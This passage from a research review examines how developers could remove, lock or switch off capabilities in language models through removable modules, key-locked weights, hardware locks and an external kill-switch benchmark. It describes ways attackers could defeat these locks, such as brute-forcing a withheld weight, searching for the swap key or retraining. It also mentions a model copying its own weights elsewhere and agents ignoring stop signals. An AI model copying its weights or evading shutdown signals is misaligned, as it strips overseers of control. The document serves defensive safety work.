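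Limiting a capability is a more promising use. Developers mostly restrict hosted models by training them to refuse and by adding classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Roland and colleagues point out that both methods leave the capability in the model, so anyone who gets past them can use all of it. If the developer has switched off the part that carries the capability, rephrasing the request shouldn't bring it back. Roland and colleagues propose giving each user only the capabilities they need, a standard principle in computer security. In their small story models, the separation held as they raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20.

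Hosting also makes two of the four requirements for a hook much easier to meet. Users can't train the capability back in unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and the developer can retest the hook after every update. The hook must still remove the capability fully and leave the model's other capabilities intact.

A hook is less selective than a classifier. Someone repairing a security flaw may need much the same knowledge as someone exploiting it, and switching off a part makes that knowledge unavailable to both, whereas a classifier can take the request into account. Hooks therefore suit a developer that knows who its users are, and classifiers are more useful when the developer knows only what users asked.

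### Released and stolen weights

A developer that plans to release a model has to delete the part first. After release, the deletion is useful only to the extent that the skill is hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues' masked model needed as much text to relearn biology as a model trained on strictly filtered data, so the best result so far protects a released copy about as well as filtering does. Unlike filtering, a removable part also lets the developer keep a full version for approved users, as with GRAM and REX, without paying for a second large training run.

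Theft is harder to guard against, because a developer who wants to switch a virology module on for some users has to keep it on a server, and a thief who copies everything there gets the module too. The developer could reduce the risk by running the general model on most of its machines and the modules on a few better-guarded ones. The same applies to a model that copies its own weights to another machine.

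### Parts whose removal causes collapse

Removing super weights or critical neurons disables the whole model, so they could only be used to shut it down, not to limit what it can do. A developer can already shut down a hosted model without them. To guard against theft, a developer could store the critical part separately, so that someone who stole the remaining weights would have a model that produces gibberish.

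Withholding a part this small would be a weak way to keep a stolen model from working. Suppose a developer stored Llama-7B without its super weight. A thief who knew the weight's position could try all 65,536 possible 16-bit values in about 18 hours, at one second each, and the right value would restore the model completely. In Llama-3.2-1B, each critical neuron involves far too many weights to guess this way. But any one of the four neurons is enough to prevent the collapse, so the thief would only have to rebuild one, perhaps with a little training.

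### Weights that need a secret key

A larger missing part should be harder to replace. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) lock a network by setting the 5% of neurons with the largest weights to zero. The positions and original values of those weights are the key. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy without the key was as low as 1.02%, about the same as guessing. Anyone who adapts the model to a new task trains only the weights in the key, so the rest of the network doesn't change and the lock still works. With earlier locks, people without the key could get up to 87% accuracy from an updated model.

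This method locks the whole model, and it was tested on image classifiers and small language classifiers. Wang and colleagues say that cracking a multi-layer network might take a supercomputer millions of years. But a thief could use training to look for any values that work, without recovering the original ones. They also found that training just this 5% can match training the whole network, although a thief would start with zeros instead of the original values an authorised user has.

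In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) try to lock a single capability. They release every weight, including those that carry that capability, but put some of them in the wrong places. The key is a list of swaps, each between two attention heads or two MLP neurons in different layers. Together, the swaps move about 5% of the weights.

Swapping parts of an ordinary model would wreck it, so they trained models with 180 and 650 million weights from scratch to work in both arrangements. The movable weights learned only from the arrangement with the key, while the other weights learned from both. This pushed the public version to rely on the weights that never move. They then froze those and trained the movable ones to minimise

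(error on private text, with the key) + β × (change in the public version's predictions),

where β sets how strongly the training protects the public version.

The versions with and without the key differed sharply in all three tests. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens, while the public version got no better at it. After training on instructions, the model won more than 85% of comparisons on an instruction-following test with the key, and about 15% without it. The smaller model memorised facts about 400 invented people, and could recall all of the facts with the key and none without it. Training in both arrangements adds only about 5% to the computation if the arrangement with the key runs once every 20 steps.

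#### How well the lock resists attack

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks, all on the model that had memorised the invented people:

- They trained the public version on half of the people and tested it on the other half. It recalled nothing about them, even after 100 passes through the data.
- They applied random portions of the key. Accuracy stayed near zero until they had applied more than 90% of it.
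- They tried to identify the movable weights by their size. This worked moderately well, with an F1 score of about 54%, but it doesn't reveal which parts to swap.

The first result is better for the defender than what Greenblatt and colleagues found with password-locked models, where one good example often unlocked most of a skill. But invented facts are an easy case for the defender, because learning one person's hobby doesn't help a model predict another's. Learning Spanish from one text does help with the next, so a more informative experiment would compare how quickly the public version and an ordinary model learn Spanish from the same text.

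The second result may also be weaker than it looks. An attacker could track the model's loss, which might improve with each correct swap long before the model answers anything correctly. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that a structured search might succeed and that they have no cryptographic proof of security.

They see the small size of the key as an advantage. For a model with 100 billion weights, it would take up about 266 kilobytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for a LoRA correction that does the same job. But a developer could instead leave a removable module out of the release and give it to approved users. A leaked module would be as damaging as a leaked key, since nobody can recall the released weights. Unlike the key, though, a withheld module can't be worked out by rearranging those weights. For a dangerous capability, that protection seems worth the extra storage.

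Other locks put the key in or near the model's input. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes scrambling a model's internal activity so that queries without the right key get only a dummy response. *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (2023) uses chosen neurons as part of a password, and the model works properly only if their activations match set values.

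*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a method that protects private data instead of a skill. In one attack, the attacker asks the model to pick the right name from a list. With 50 names, attackers without a valid key succeeded in 4% to 16% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time, so some information probably still leaks.

### Weights tied to hardware

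Encryption is a more familiar way to lock a model. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypt every weight of a trained network with keys derived from one master key, and report that fine-tuning the encrypted network doesn't bypass the encryption. In *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023), the chip generates the key using a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so another chip of the same design would produce a different key.

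*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to make running a model on unauthorised hardware inconvenient, rather than prevent it. One approach makes the weights incompatible with quantization, so a thief can't compress the model to fit cheaper hardware. Another ties the model's operation to traits of the chip, such as how many clock cycles an arithmetic operation takes.

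These locks protect against people who have the weights but not the key or the chip. They do little against an authorised user who turns hostile, because the model has to work for that user. Anyone who can read the decrypted weights out of the chip has a copy that works without the lock. The locks also disable either the whole model or none of it. To shut down a remote copy, someone would need a way to make the chip stop supplying the key.

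### What developers do now

Anthropic already offers different capabilities to different users, but apparently without relying on removable parts. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

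Safeguards outside the weights have side effects too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the previous versions, cites Anthropic's figures for a coding test. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, although the two have identical weights and the affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. When the safeguards are triggered, a weaker model takes over. In Anthropic's tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack got its answer from that weaker model.

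Classifiers are also quick to replace. Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 with a new one. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it blocks the technique behind the export controls in over 99% of cases. But if a removable part turned out to be in the wrong place, the developer might have to train the model again.

Moonshot, a Chinese company that releases its weights, can't rely on classifiers that it runs itself. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a decision that Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, connects with growing fears about autonomous hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

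| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Another is that exploiting software depends heavily on general programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. For the same reason, deleting a "hacking" module would leave most of the skill in place if most of that skill is ordinary programming.

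No developer appears to have reported using removable parts to limit a released model, although Anthropic has published research on them.

### Stopping an agent from outside

People without access to a model's weights may still influence it through what it reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, call this an external kill switch, as opposed to an internal one that changes the model or the software around it. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful prompts and places a stop signal in the second page each agent visits. They measured how often the agent stopped immediately, excluding runs where it had already refused.

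The best of four kinds of signal stopped agents in 47% of cases on average, but the rate varied widely by model. One version of Grok-4.3 stopped 98% of the time. Averaged over all four signals, GPT-5.2 stopped 46% of the time and Gemma 4 stopped 9% of the time. When the agent's operator had told it to ignore such signals, the best one worked only 16% of the time. A model whose owner had removed its safety training still stopped in 39% of cases.

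The signals also disrupted legitimate work. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of harmless tasks without a signal, 22% with the best overall signal, and under 1% with the runner-up. Lee and colleagues made sure the agents always saw the signal, so real websites would probably stop fewer of them. Each result comes from a single run.

An external switch can reach agents run by strangers, which an internal one cannot do once other people have the weights. But the external switch works only if the agent complies, and a hostile operator can make compliance less likely with a single instruction.

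### Are hooks worth building?

One argument for hooks is that they would fail in different ways from other safeguards. A prompt that fools a classifier doesn't restore a missing skill, so an attacker would have to defeat both. Hooks could also reduce the pressure to weaken a model for everyone, because vaccine researchers could have the virology module while the public version goes without it. Even a breakable hook could help protect released weights. Many people who might misuse a model have neither the data nor the expertise to retrain it, and turning an afternoon's work into a serious project would stop some of them. GRAM's results improved with model size, which is some reason to expect the method to work on larger models.

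However, hooks seem to work best on a company's own servers, where developers need them least because classifiers already provide much of the same protection and the company can stop the service. Neither option is available once the weights are released, and a determined user can retrain the model. If that user publishes the repaired weights, the protection is undone for everybody. A user could also switch models. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, according to Constantin, so Moonshot's restraint doesn't keep the skill from anyone who can download DeepSeek's model.

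A developer also has to decide before or during training which capabilities to isolate, but may discover a dangerous one only when testing the finished model. Isolating capabilities could do harm if it seems to work and leads a company to release a model that it would otherwise have kept private.

Much of the disagreement is about how separable the dangerous skills are from useful ones, and how hard it is to restore them in large models. Experiments could answer both questions. Virology seems easier to separate than hacking, because less of it overlaps with what most users want.

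### How a developer could check a hook

The experiments on heads, weights and modules suggest a procedure for testing a hook before relying on it:

1. Test the skill in several ways. Use multiple-choice questions, free answers and practical tasks, including some that played no part in finding the hook. The head in Llama-3.2-3B that seemed to carry all hazardous knowledge probably only handled answer letters.
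2. Compare the deletion with matched controls. Delete many random sets of parts with the same number, type and size, and replace the hook's output with its mean as well as with zero.
3. Report neighbouring skills separately instead of averaging them. The tests should include writing long answers, which a damaged model may no longer be able to do.
4. Try to restore the skill without training. Adjust the replacement values, round the weights, add signals to the residual stream, and put relevant documents in the prompt.
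5. Measure the cost of relearning. Train until the skill returns instead of stopping at a fixed budget, and try several kinds of text and learning rates. Then do the same with a model that never had the skill but is equally good at everything else.
6. Repeat the tests after every change to the model, including fine-tuning and compression.

The fifth step gives a number that developers could compare across methods:

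relearning ratio = tokens needed after deletion ÷ tokens needed by a model that never had the skill.

A ratio of 1 means the deletion worked as well as never teaching the skill. Measured against Shilov and colleagues' strictly filtered model, RMU has a ratio of 0.14 (13 million ÷ 92 million) and Selective Gradient Masking has a ratio of 1.

A high ratio could also mean that the attack was badly designed. To check, the developer could run the same attack on a password-locked model, which is known to have the skill. If the attack can't unlock that model with little effort, it is too weak to show that the hook works.
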